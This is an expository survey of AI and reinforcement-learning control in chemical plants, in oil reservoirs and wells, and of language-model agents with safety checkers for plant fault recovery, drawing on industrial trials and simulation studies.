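The water-tank program trained for 30 trials, which took about four hours. One version took a single set of readings before each move, and the level never settled. The other took four sets, half a second apart, which also showed whether the level was rising or falling. It brought the level to within five percentage points of the target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID loop.

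Once settled, however, the PID loop averaged 29.96% and the learned policy 31.36%, so PID was more accurate. Takami and colleagues tuned the PID loop with a 1942 rule that tends to produce overshoot, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, claims more broadly in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that FKDPP settles faster than PID and without overshooting in a variety of experiments.

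The figure of thirty trials also counts only the final, successful training run. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) notes that much of the time spent getting reinforcement learning to work goes into adjusting the algorithm's settings by trial and error. It proposes a variant that keeps improving even when those settings are poor. Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says a whole project, including modelling and safety checks, typically takes one to two years (*AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, Chemical Processing, 2025).

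### The column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling the mixture and drawing off the part that boils more easily. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so the heat supply and the liquid level must stay within narrow limits. The column gets its heat from steam and recovered waste heat. Using more waste heat saves steam, but operators had to do this without disturbing the liquid level or spoiling the product.

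They did this by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant control system and with advanced process control (APC), the industry's term for model-based methods such as model predictive control. Weather caused much of the difficulty, because rain or snow could suddenly change the outside temperature. Yokogawa (2022) argues that PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, and that APC copes badly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in feed composition and changes in the equipment.

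Japan's industry ministry subsidized the project, which began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR Corporation. Yokogawa built a simulator of the process and trained the policy on it. Gopalakrishnan says the policy's inputs included the outside temperature. The policy set the positions of the two valves directly, rather than giving setpoints to PID loops.

Engineers then compared the policy's choices with live data and past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain what the policy was doing or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training it. For the next six months, the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant control system.

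Direct control ran for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that during that time nobody took over manually and the column made no product outside its specification. Fixed rules limited what the program could do, the plant's alarms and safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch back to ordinary control.

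A member of the plant's staff recalled several phone calls during the test from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The zero in the record therefore includes times when an operator had doubts but asked first and left the program running. The plant's staff say that operators are now comfortable with the AI and have learned new techniques by watching it.

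After a maintenance shutdown, the program went back into service in April 2022 and ran for most of a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Sakura reported in 2026 that it had been in use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. The staff say it keeps the level within 5% of the target, and they would like to reach 2%.

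The figure Yokogawa quotes most often is a 40% cut in steam. A footnote in Yokogawa (2023) defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which is only part of the plant's total steam use, and the announcement gives no tonnage. The baseline also comes from manual control. Operators could adjust two valves only every 15 minutes, so they had good reason to keep a margin of extra steam, and any working automatic controller would probably have recovered some of it. The 40% therefore includes gains from both automation and learning.

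Yokogawa calls the test a world first, based on its own survey of cases in which AI directly changed valve positions or similar outputs at a chemical plant. The claim therefore does not cover AI that writes setpoints.

### Does the policy keep learning?

Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa trains its reinforcement learning agents on a separate system and installs a small program at the plant, which exchanges readings and commands with the plant control system. The evidence from Yokkaichi suggests that the program does not keep experimenting with the plant. People made the improvements there, with Yokogawa's engineers using operating data to prepare the version that started in April 2022. The plant's staff were working on another version and said they could go straight back to the current one if the new one failed.

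Some of Yokogawa's marketing suggests that its controllers keep learning during operation. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write that reinforcement learning "adapts in real time". That phrase could also describe a fixed policy, which responds differently to a cold morning and a hot afternoon without changing the rule that links readings to valve moves. None of these accounts includes an explicit statement that learning stops during operation, but they best fit a fixed policy that engineers replace from time to time.

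Keeping a controller's policy fixed during operation helps with safety but adds upkeep. Engineers can test the policy before installing it and know that the same one will be running a month later. The policy also cannot learn to avoid whatever makes operators intervene. However, it will not adjust as equipment fouls and ages, so somebody has to notice when it no longer suits the plant.

It is less certain than Yokogawa has implied that its control model can tolerate changes to the plant. In 2023 the company announced that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown, and presented this as proof of robustness. Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version went into use after the shutdown. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the column ran well afterwards at least partly because engineers had revised the model.

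### Several agents at Fadhili

Aramco, the Saudi national oil company, has used FKDPP on a larger task at its Fadhili gas plant, where several agents control the removal of hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, steam heats the liquid to drive them off, and pumps send the liquid back to be reused. The gas stays impure if too little liquid circulates, but circulating more than necessary wastes steam and electricity.

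Aramco and Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and brought them into service in three phases. In late 2025 the companies reported that, by their own figures, the plant was using 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. As at Yokkaichi, the size of such savings depends partly on how large a margin people kept before.

Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that the agents complement one another and work independently. Both can be true if each agent makes its own decisions but responds to the effects of the others' decisions. When one agent sends more amine round the loop, for instance, the liquid needs more steam, and an agent controlling steam has to respond. Each agent is in effect part of the plant that the others have learned to control. Replacing one could therefore upset the rest, and engineers would have to retest the whole group. Going back to an earlier version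 is much simpler with the single policy at Yokkaichi.

### An AI-driven control room at Ruwais

In 2025, Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, and the petrochemical company Borouge announced a trial of what they described as the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. The trial was planned for Borouge's complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates.

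Yokogawa classifies control-room AI by whether it moves valves, enters setpoints or only suggests setpoints. The first two automate decisions, while the third is advisory. A control room whose AI only made suggestions could still be called "AI-driven". Honeywell sells both predictive advice for operators and automatic control, so the label alone does not show how much authority the software has.

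In the 2025 announcement, the companies expected benefits such as better energy efficiency and lower costs from a trial they had not yet carried out. These expectations are not comparable with the steam figures from Yokkaichi and Fadhili, which come from operating plants. A comparable result from Ruwais would be the change in energy use per tonne of product, or in the number of operator actions per shift, with the automated functions switched on.

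### Compared with model predictive control

At Yokkaichi, a learned policy outperformed people who adjusted two valves by hand. That result doesn't show whether it can outperform a good predictive controller. The plant's failed attempts with APC are evidence against the controllers its engineers tried, but weaker evidence against a predictive controller built on a detailed, nonlinear model of the column. Yokogawa had to produce a model of the column anyway to train the policy.

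In the most direct comparison, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran their learned policy on a commercial simulator of an entire plant making vinyl acetate, a raw material for glues and paints. The policy raised output and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. Yokogawa (2018) had earlier announced a stronger result, saying that FKDPP went "far beyond" conventional control and manual operation when it controlled four valves in the distillation stage of a simulated vinyl acetate plant. The experiments differed in scale, but Zhu and colleagues compared their policy with a more demanding alternative.

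A learned controller that only matches predictive control can still be the better choice if it is easier to build or run. Bloor and colleagues note that predictive control's repeated calculations become hard when the process is strongly nonlinear or uncertain, or when the controller must choose between discrete options, such as switching a pump on or off. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) presents reinforcement learning as a promising alternative where a very complex model limits predictive control. Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out that modern controllers also need upkeep, because they rely on high-quality models that engineers have to refit when performance declines.

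Learning without a model is a smaller advantage than it looks. Zhu and colleagues (2020) stress that their program learned "without any knowledge of the model", meaning that it never used the process equations, but it practised on a simulator that somebody had to build with those equations. When the plant changes, engineers may have to update the simulator and retrain the policy. Gopalakrishnan says that FKDPP does not depend heavily on an accurate simulator and can draw on the plant's historical behaviour. If so, that would be a real advantage over predictive control, but ENEOS still spent six months checking the policy's recommendations on the real column before letting it act.

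Predictive control is easier to check than a learned policy, and easier to correct while it runs. An engineer can read its model and its list of limits, and can see why it chose a move by looking at its plan. If engineers decide that the level in a column must never exceed 60%, they enter the number and the controller uses it in the next calculation, although the level can still exceed 60% if the model underestimates how fast it will rise. To give a learned policy a new limit, engineers have to retrain it and repeat the tests, or put a separate rule around it, as ENEOS did. The same applies to a change of goal, such as giving up some steam savings for purer product.

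Some researchers have tried to make learned policies readable. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes a program that learned from records of a simulated batch reactor and produced its policy as a short equation, which engineers could install as an ordinary block in the plant's control software. The equation adjusts the existing controller's temperature setpoint. In tests at four target temperatures, it reduced the average deviation by 30% to 38% at three and by 0.3% at the fourth, compared with the reactor's default controller. These results don't show how it would compare with a predictive controller.

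Other controllers combine predictive control with reinforcement learning. In *GP–RL–MPC* (2026), predictive control chooses the moves, while a learned function estimates the long-term value of the state each move leads to and how uncertain that estimate is. An adjustable coefficient sets how heavily the controller weighs that uncertainty. The test case is a simulated reactor in which the desired product turns into something else if it stays too long. This combination keeps an explicit model that engineers can inspect and uses learning to account for effects beyond the model's planning horizon.

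Sakura said ENEOS did not want to replace PID or APC "where they already work well", and looked for a task that still needed frequent action by operators. Under that policy, learned control takes over work that people were doing by hand, so the operators who might one day have to resume it get less practice.

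## How far has AI control of oil and gas reservoirs gone?

Automated systems now adjust pumps, gas injection and valves on well over a thousand individual wells, but the published evidence for learned control of a whole reservoir comes from simulations. A reservoir produces for decades, so a month of good output is little evidence that its operating plan is good. By contrast, the first test of direct AI control at Yokkaichi took 35 days, which was long enough to show whether the distillation column held its level.

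### The closed loop underground

Geosteering determines where a well runs through the rock, and reservoir management determines how to operate it afterwards. At first, natural pressure pushes the oil up the wells, but this recovers only 5–15% of it, according to Van den Hof, Jansen and Heemink's *Recent developments in model-based optimization and control of subsurface flow*. Operators then commonly use waterflooding, injecting water through some wells to push the oil towards others.

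The water advances unevenly. Some reservoirs contain the sandy channels of ancient rivers, and fluid moves through these far more easily than through the surrounding mudstone. Water can run along a channel and reach a production well while much of the oil on either side stays in place. Engineers call this arrival water breakthrough. The well then produces more and more water until it becomes unprofitable and the operator closes it.

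Closed-loop reservoir management tries to direct the water better by repeating three steps:

1. Engineers fit a simulator to production data. The simulator divides the reservoir into blocks, and software adjusts the properties of each block until the simulated flows and pressures match the measured ones. This is history matching.
2. An optimisation program searches for the injection and production rates that would earn the most over the rest of the field's life.
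3. The operator applies the first of these settings, collects new data and returns to step 1.

Jansen's *Model-Based Control of Subsurface Flow* presented the closed-loop approach as an emerging way to recover more oil with techniques from process control. It resembles model predictive control, except that the model changes in every cycle and the planning period shrinks as the field nears the end of its life. "Closed-loop" here means that data flow back into the model, though a person may still approve every plan.

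In 2012, Van den Hof and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported using the full cycle on a working field, although companies were using parts of it. One difficulty is that water moves slowly through the reservoir, even though a new valve setting changes the pressure across it almost at once. The process also "can only be run once", whereas engineers in many chemical plants can apply the lessons of one batch to the next. Figures for water and gas at individual wells can also be wrong by tens of percent, although companies measure a field's total oil output accurately for tax and sales.

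### What the optimiser maximises

The usual objective is net present value (NPV), the field's total income after costs, with later income counting for less:

NPV = sum over all time steps of [(r_o × q_o − r_w × q_w − r_inj × q_inj) × Δt ÷ (1 + b)^(t/τ)]

Here q_o, q_w and q_inj are the daily volumes of oil produced, water produced and water injected. r_o is the price of oil, and r_w and r_inj are the costs of handling produced water and of injecting water. Δt is the length of the time step in days, t is the time since the start, b is the discount rate and τ is the period it applies to, usually a year.

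Siraj, Van den Hof and Jansen (2017), in *Handling geological and economic uncertainties in balancing short-term and long-term objectives*, used an oil price of $126 per cubic metre, a water-handling cost of $19 and an injection cost of $6. At those values, a field that produces 100 cubic metres of oil and 50 of water a day and injects 150 would earn 12,600 − 950 − 900 = $10,750 a day. With a discount rate of 10% a year, an identical day ten years later would add only about $4,100 to the discounted total.

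The conventional alternative to optimisation is reactive control, in which the operator runs each well until it is no longer profitable and then closes it. At these prices, if a cubic metre of water is injected for every cubic metre produced, a well becomes unprofitable when water makes up about 83% of its output. Reactive control needs no forecast, but it responds to water breakthrough only after it happens.

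### Errors that an optimiser can exploit

An optimiser searches for the plan that works best in a model of the reservoir, but the model is partly wrong. In *Robust Optimization of Oil Reservoir Flooding* (2006), Van Essen, Zandvliet and colleagues warned that these errors could make a supposedly optimal plan worse than the alternatives.

Suppose the model contains an unbroken mudstone barrier between an injection well and a production well, but the real barrier has a gap. In the model, heavy injection beside the barrier pushes oil elsewhere and never floods the production well, so the optimiser will favour that plan. In the field, the water goes straight through the gap. The more settings an optimiser can vary, the more chances it has to find a plan that depends on an error of this kind.

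Matching past data does not remove these mistakes. Jansen, van Essen and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based production optimization and history matching*, took 18 months of production data from a small simulated reservoir with 12 wells. They looked for the rock properties that would give the highest and lowest future income while still matching the data. Under the same operating plan, forecasts for the next four and a half years ranged from 63% below the average to 63% above it. On a larger simulated field with ten years of data, two models that matched the data almost equally well still differed by 19.5% in NPV.

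A reservoir simulator may have an unknown value for each of a million blocks, while the data come from a few wells. Van den Hof and colleagues point out that most of the information in a fitted model therefore comes from what geologists assumed beforehand.

Robust optimisation reduces the problem by scoring each plan on many possible models:

average NPV = (1/N) × [NPV in model 1 + NPV in model 2 + … + NPV in model N]

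Suppose one of ten models contains the barrier. Plan X, which relies on the barrier, earns 60 in that model and 30 in each of the other nine, an average of 33. Plan Y earns 45 in all ten. An optimiser given only the model with the barrier would choose X, while one that averaged over all ten would choose Y.

Siraj and colleagues made this comparison with 100 versions of the 12-well reservoir. They produced 100 plans, each the best for one version, and a single robust plan. The robust plan earned more on average across all the versions than any of the other plans.

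Averaging protects against errors that differ from model to model, but not against an error that all the models share, such as an unsuspected fault. A good average can also include some very poor outcomes. When Jansen and colleagues maximised the worst outcome instead of the average, the worst outcome rose by 3.6% and the average fell by 1.5%. They also tried penalising the spread of outcomes, but this strongly reduced the best outcomes, which operators want to keep.

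### Learned policies in simulated reservoirs

Repeating the history match and the optimisation takes a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning can do most of it in advance by training a policy on many possible reservoirs before it receives data from the real one. Several early studies gave the policy the pressure and fluid content of every block in the reservoir model, which no operator can measure in the field. Nasir and Durlofsky (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems*, gave theirs only flow rates, pressures and water shares from the wells, with measurement errors added. A neural network that retains earlier readings uses these data to set each well's pressure.

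Nasir and Durlofsky's first test field had four injection wells and five production wells. After 200 days at fixed settings, the policy made seven decisions, 200 days apart. They generated 1,000 possible layouts of sandy channels, trained the policy on 952 of them in 135,000 simulation runs, and tested it on 45 others. The policy beat a robust plan on 44 of the 45, by an average of 14.7%. In a three-dimensional version with five styles of geology, the average gain was 33%.

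These gains mostly reflect the value of feedback, because the robust plan was fixed in advance. A fairer comparison is with traditional closed-loop management, which also uses new data. Nasir and Durlofsky made that comparison on only three simulated fields. The learned policy earned $465 million against the traditional method's $454 million on the first, $598 million against $559 million on the second and $551 million against $540 million on the third, an average gain of about 4%. It also needed 76% less computing.

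A learned policy can also exploit its training models. When training ran far beyond 500 rounds, results on the unfamiliar layouts held back from training stopped following results on the training layouts, because the policy was fitting peculiarities of the training reservoirs. Nasir and Durlofsky therefore stopped at 500 rounds and kept the version that did best on the held-back layouts. But those layouts also served as the test, and they were generated from the same geological specification as the training set, so the results don't show how the policy would perform in a kind of rock that nobody had modelled.

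Nasir and Durlofsky's *Multi-Asset Closed-Loop Reservoir Management Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the method to a single policy for several fields with different numbers of wells. It also limits how much a well's setting can change between decisions, which makes the results more practical for operators. Researchers have since applied the approach to carbon dioxide storage in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) and to geothermal energy in *Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The geothermal policy sets injection rates based on the temperature and pressure throughout the reservoir, so at a real site it would first need an estimate of both.

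A six-month advisory trial like the one at Yokkaichi would show very little about reservoir control, because a policy that produces a recommendation every 200 days would produce at most one in that time.

### What runs in real fields

The systems that do act by themselves control single wells or small groups of wells. Many work on gas lift, in which the operator injects gas into a well to lighten the fluid so that more of it rises. The well produces less oil than it could if the injection rate is too low or too high. A program can change the rate, measure the result and keep the better setting, without a model of the reservoir.

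ExxonMobil has the largest of these deployments. JPT's *Artificial Lift-2025* (2025) reports that an automated system manages gas lift on more than 1,300 of the company's wells in the Permian Basin. The system tests each well by remotely changing its injection setpoint, updates a model of the pressure in the well and uses machine learning where a well has no gauge. The same article describes a project led by the producer Vital Energy in which neural networks write setpoints for electric pumps on more than 200 wells.

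ExxonMobil is extending closed-loop pump control to all its Permian wells, according to JPT's *Maximizing Every Barrel*. The system runs about 20 checks, including one on whether the surface equipment can handle the extra output.

ADNOC's RoboWell, developed by the Abu Dhabi firm AIQ, adjusts gas-lifted wells within set operating conditions. World Oil's *Halliburton, AIQ, ADNOC launch AI-enabled autonomous well control solution to maximize production* (2023) describes its launch at an onshore field. In 2024 it reached ten wells at the offshore NASR field, and Zawya reported plans for more than 300 wells that year. SLB staff describe smaller installations in JPT's *Edge Computing and IIoT Enable Autonomous Artificial Lift and Well Optimization*. One opens and closes chokes on gas wells in Louisiana to clear out liquid that would otherwise block the flow.

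| System | Wells | What it adjusts | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, Permian | more than 1,300 | gas injection | about 2% more production | JPT |
| Vital Energy, Permian | more than 200 | electric pumps | 2–4% more oil | JPT |
| RoboWell, NASR | 10 at first | gas injection | "up to 30% optimization" of gas use | ADNOC |
| SLB, Louisiana | 9 | chokes | 70–139% more gas over 63–83 days | SLB staff, in JPT |
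| SLB, North Dakota | 8 | rod pumps | 15% more production, inferred | SLB staff, in JPT |
| ORTOmation, Delaware Basin | 5 | gas injection | 44% less lift gas | Ogden-Swift and Oram |

As in drilling, the largest percentage gains come from small trials, so the 2% gain across more than 1,300 wells is the better guide. The Louisiana wells had previously run on manual or calendar-based cycles, which left obvious room for improvement.

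Ogden-Swift and Oram, who work for the vendor, report in *Closed-loop optimization improves Permian gas lift* that engineers in the five-well trial gave the software more authority as their confidence grew. The engineers began with limits close to the existing injection rates and allowed only small changes, then widened both. The software pauses if a flow controller is in the wrong mode or the compressor appears to have stopped.

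Other widely used systems mainly support decisions. Chevron has used its AI assistant, GEORGE, for more than 5,000 wells, but its general manager for production engineering, Peter Nesom, describes it as a partner to the engineers. *Pilot Test for Continuous Production Optimization Using a Digital Solution* (2026) covers daily surveillance and the evaluation of possible changes on 441 wells. In the Bakken field of North Dakota, ExxonMobil's software forecasts each well's output every week and calculates the best gas rates. JPT's *ExxonMobil's Machine Learning Workflow Boosts Bakken Output* reports that the software was deployed on more than 200 wells, of which just over 50 had been optimised at least once. The number of connected wells can therefore be much larger than the number whose settings have changed.

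The reported benefits of all these systems are current production, lower gas use and longer equipment life. But a pump that draws harder lowers the pressure around the well, which may bring in water or gas sooner. Nesom told the conference that a change to protect surface equipment "may leave barrels in the reservoir". Automated systems therefore already affect reservoirs one well at a time, even where no program optimises the whole reservoir.

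### Harm that outlasts the policy

Early water breakthrough is hard to reverse because water flows more easily through rock that already contains a lot of water. Reducing injection slows the flow, but the water still bypasses the same oil.

Van Essen and colleagues note that rising pressure may rupture the reservoir rock. If the pressure drops too far, gas comes out of the oil and complicates production. They therefore considered only plans in which the wells inject as much fluid as they produce at each step.

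Injection can also cause earthquakes. Friction holds the two sides of a geological fault in place, but higher fluid pressure in the fault reduces that friction and may let them slip. The pressure keeps spreading after the pumps stop, so earthquakes can continue even after an operator has made the right correction.

The NPV formula has no term for cracked rock or earthquakes, so an optimiser does not account for them unless engineers add a cost or a limit. The formula does count lost oil, but it discounts losses that are many years away.

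### When the worse policy looks better

A field with ten years left could be run under either of two imaginary policies. Under policy A, the field produces at a high rate from the start and earns 100 a year for three years. Water then breaks through, and the field earns 20 a year for the remaining seven. Under policy B, the water advances more slowly and the field earns 60 a year for all ten years.

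| Total earned by the end of | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 300 | 180 |
| Year 6 | 360 | 360 |
| Year 10 | 440 | 600 |

A reviewer who compared the totals in year three would approve A, the worse policy. B's total does not catch up with A's until the end of year six. By then, switching from A to B would not bring in 60 a year, because the water has already reached the wells.

Discounting at 10% a year, with income counted at the end of each year, narrows B's lead to 369 against 322 and delays the crossover to year eight. Above a rate of about 20%, A is worth more. Whether A is a mistake therefore depends partly on the discount rate, which people choose before the optimiser starts.

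A real reviewer would have even less information, because the field can follow only one policy. The reviewer would have to compare A's actual income of 100 a year with a forecast that B would have earned 60, made by a model whose long-range predictions may be badly wrong.

Simulations by Siraj and colleagues show the same pattern. Over 3,600 days, reactive control earned more than the robust plan at first but less by the end. An early comparison would have favored reactive control, although the robust plan protected better against errors in the model.

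They reduced the conflict by optimising twice. They first found the highest long-term income, averaged over the 100 models. Then they searched for the plan with the most early income among those within 0.3% of that figure. Early income improved greatly at almost no long-term cost, because many different plans earn nearly the same total.

Reviewers can also check the share of water in each well's output, which may start to rise before earnings fall, and use repeated seismic surveys to track the water between wells. Either could reveal A's problem while the operator can still move the injection elsewhere.

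## Can language-model agents recover a plant from faults?

The controllers described so far do jobs that engineers defined in advance, such as holding a level or following a planned path. Equipment faults often fall outside those jobs. When one occurs, the operators usually have to work out what has failed and choose a response before the safety instrumented system shuts the process down. In *OperAItor*'s examples, they might start the spare when a pump fails, or run the plant more slowly when a heat exchanger deteriorates.

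Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that engineers can program responses only to faults they foresee. When an unforeseen fault occurs, an operator who may never have seen it before has to piece together information from piping diagrams, lists of operating limits and informal procedures while alarms keep arriving.

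Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request, look useful here because they can read those documents and suggest a response. A reinforcement learning policy would first need many simulated examples of the fault. But the tutorial also warns that language models may invent component names, propose infeasible actions or ignore a valve's limits. A language-model agent is software that passes plant readings to such a model and turns its answers into commands, so researchers have put a checker between the model and the plant to catch such errors.

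### Propose, check, retry

Most of the designs published in 2025 and 2026 follow roughly the same sequence:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault and sends the agent the readings, the alarms and the relevant plant information.
2. The language model proposes an action, such as lowering a setpoint or starting a spare pump.
3. A checker tests the proposal against rules, in a simulation or both.
4. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
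5. If every attempt fails, a conservative preset policy or a person takes over.

Checking a command against rules is almost instant. The check can confirm that a valve exists and that the plant's current state permits the command, but it cannot show whether the reactor will reach a new temperature setpoint when the cooling valve is already fully open. Predicting that requires a digital twin, a simulation that starts from the plant's current condition.

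One check in *OperAItor* simulates the next 30 minutes twice, once with the proposed action and once without it. For a reading with an upper limit, it calculates:

margin = (limit − reading) / (limit − normal reading)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The check rejects any action that would cross a limit or make the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than it would be with no action. The simulated distillation column normally runs at 1.0 bar and shuts down at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar with no action and 1.22 bar with the proposed action, the margins are 0.60 and 0.37. The check rejects the action because the difference, 0.23, is more than 0.2.

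Vyas and colleagues write in their tutorial that the language model "never holds execution authority", because every proposal has to pass the checker. But if no person reviews the accepted proposals, the system is still a closed loop, and the checker determines what is executed.

### Mixing tanks and a reactor

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg tested the design on two simulated units. In the first, which copies a four-tank liquid-mixing unit in the Hamburg laboratory, the agent chooses which valves and pumps to run. In the second, a cooled reactor with three PID loops, the agent changes the loops' setpoints. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

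| Unit | Fault | Successes, GPT-4.1-mini | Successes, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing tanks | clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing tanks | faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing tanks | leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

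Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the unit and the model. In the fouled reactor, the cooling valve kept opening until it reached its limit. The agent then cut the feed rate, which lowered production somewhat but reduced the heat from the reaction.

GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of mistake with the tanks. When the main pump weakened, it correctly chose the route through the bypass pump but often switched on the main pump as well. When a sensor failed, it sometimes chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked.

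When the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries and succeeded every time. GPT-4o-mini never recovered when its first proposal failed. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct a passing error but not a persistent misunderstanding of the fault.

A reactor run counted as a failure if the preset fallback took over, even when the fallback kept the reactor running. The score of 4 out of 10 for the stuck valve therefore measures how often the agent found an answer, and the plant may have been safe more often than that. But the test was easier than an operator's job in one way, because the researchers assumed that the monitoring software had already identified the fault.

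### When the process does not wait

An earlier Imperial College study, Vyas and Mercangöz's *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), tested the design on physical equipment, though only on a laboratory bench. The agent had to hold the average temperature of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. It took 34 seconds on average to answer, and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters kept running at their old power in the meantime, so the readings behind each answer were soon out of date. This led to more retries and further delays.

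With GPT-3.5, the average temperature error on the real heaters was 35% larger than with a PID loop. In a simulation that allowed for the delay, the error was about three times the PID loop's, although both errors were smaller than on the hardware. Some models also got the physics wrong. In one set of 30-second predictions, the final temperature was 3.3 degrees too high.

The same study tested planning separately, on random maps of up to 25 plant states and the permitted moves between them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route from the faulty state to normal operation within five retries. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps and often proposed a route that the checker had just rejected. The test shows that the better models can follow explicit rules, but not that a plant needs a language model for this task, because an ordinary route-finding program solves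 such maps exactly.

The experiments also left out the last safeguard. In the design, a conservative policy or a person takes over when the retries run out. In the map test, the software instead kept the last route, and in the heater test it applied the best proposal available.

For an agent to be fast enough, the process has to leave it this much time:

time until the limit > detection + attempts × (proposal + check) + time for the action to work

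If a reactor is 4 degrees below its limit and warming by 1 degree a minute, it will reach the limit in 240 seconds. If detection takes 60 seconds and each of four attempts takes 40, only 20 seconds remain for the extra cooling to have an effect. According to the tutorial, delays of tens of seconds are acceptable for batch processes and slow supervisory decisions, but not for fast control loops.

Later simulations mostly set this problem aside. *OperAItor* stops the plant's clock while the agent decides, so a slow answer costs nothing.

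### What the checker adds

*OperAItor* gives the most direct comparison of different checkers. Its simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, and has eight control loops and 11 protective functions. The test covers 20 scenarios with one or more faults, including failed pumps, a leaking drum, a biased pressure sensor and a heater stuck at high output. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With a checked agent based on GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, it stopped in five to eight. At assumed prices, the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss.

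The kind of checker made a large difference for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. When the only check was whether the plant could carry out the command, 13 scenarios ended in a stop. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced this to seven. These rules accept measurements and alarms as evidence, but not the model's own diagnosis. When a second call to the same model judged the proposals instead, 15 scenarios ended in a stop. *OperAItor* notes that two calls to one model may make the same errors.

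Rejecting proposals can also lead to a plant stop. If every attempt fails the rule check, the agent sends no new command, and most of these faults stop the plant when nobody acts. In four scenarios where the column's condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions tested could have prevented a stop, so better checking would not have helped.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a larger experiment by an engineer at the Saudi chemical company SABIC. It used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a standard test since the 1990s. The agent could change nine setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. For most actions, the checker simulated the next six hours. It had exact information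 about the state of the plant and the disturbance under way, which no real checker would have.

Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with four agent configurations: Claude Sonnet-5 at high and low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each run covered 48 hours of plant time. Three of the 156 runs with an agent ended in an automatic shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 runs under basic control alone.

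In all three failures, the checker had approved every action the agent carried out. In one, the feed's composition was varying in a way that basic control could handle alone, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions in less than six hours. Each action looked safe by itself, but together they made the liquid levels swing slowly, and a vessel downstream ran low about seven hours after the last action. The checker could not detect this because it assessed each action separately, over six hours.

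All 39 runs with Sonnet-5 at high effort stayed within the shutdown limits, both with the checker and after Alhazmi removed it. The simulation had not rejected any of the model's 468 decisions. The short menu of prepared actions may have done more than the checker to keep the plant safe.

Conventional automation also did as well as the agents or better at avoiding shutdowns. With all the prepared control functions switched on from the start, the plant had no shutdowns, and the agents made 6–12% less product than this setup. A simple table of nine alarm rules also avoided every shutdown. The language models were much better at naming the cause of a fault. Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, compared with three for the alarm rules. But the four agent configurations also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs when they should have left the plant alone.

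### Faults that the checker does not know

The argument for a checker is that an unreliable language model is acceptable if the checker blocks every unsafe action. This argument holds for errors the checker can recognise, such as a command to a pump that does not exist, but it is much weaker for unfamiliar faults. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge in *From Detection to Action* that a digital twin can test responses only to faults that somebody has already modelled.

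Suppose debris blocks a cooling-water pipe, but the digital twin models the pipe as clear. The agent proposes opening the valve further, the twin predicts a lower temperature, and the checker approves. In the real plant, the temperature keeps rising. Language models were appealing because they might handle faults outside the programmed logic, but the twin is least likely to include those faults.

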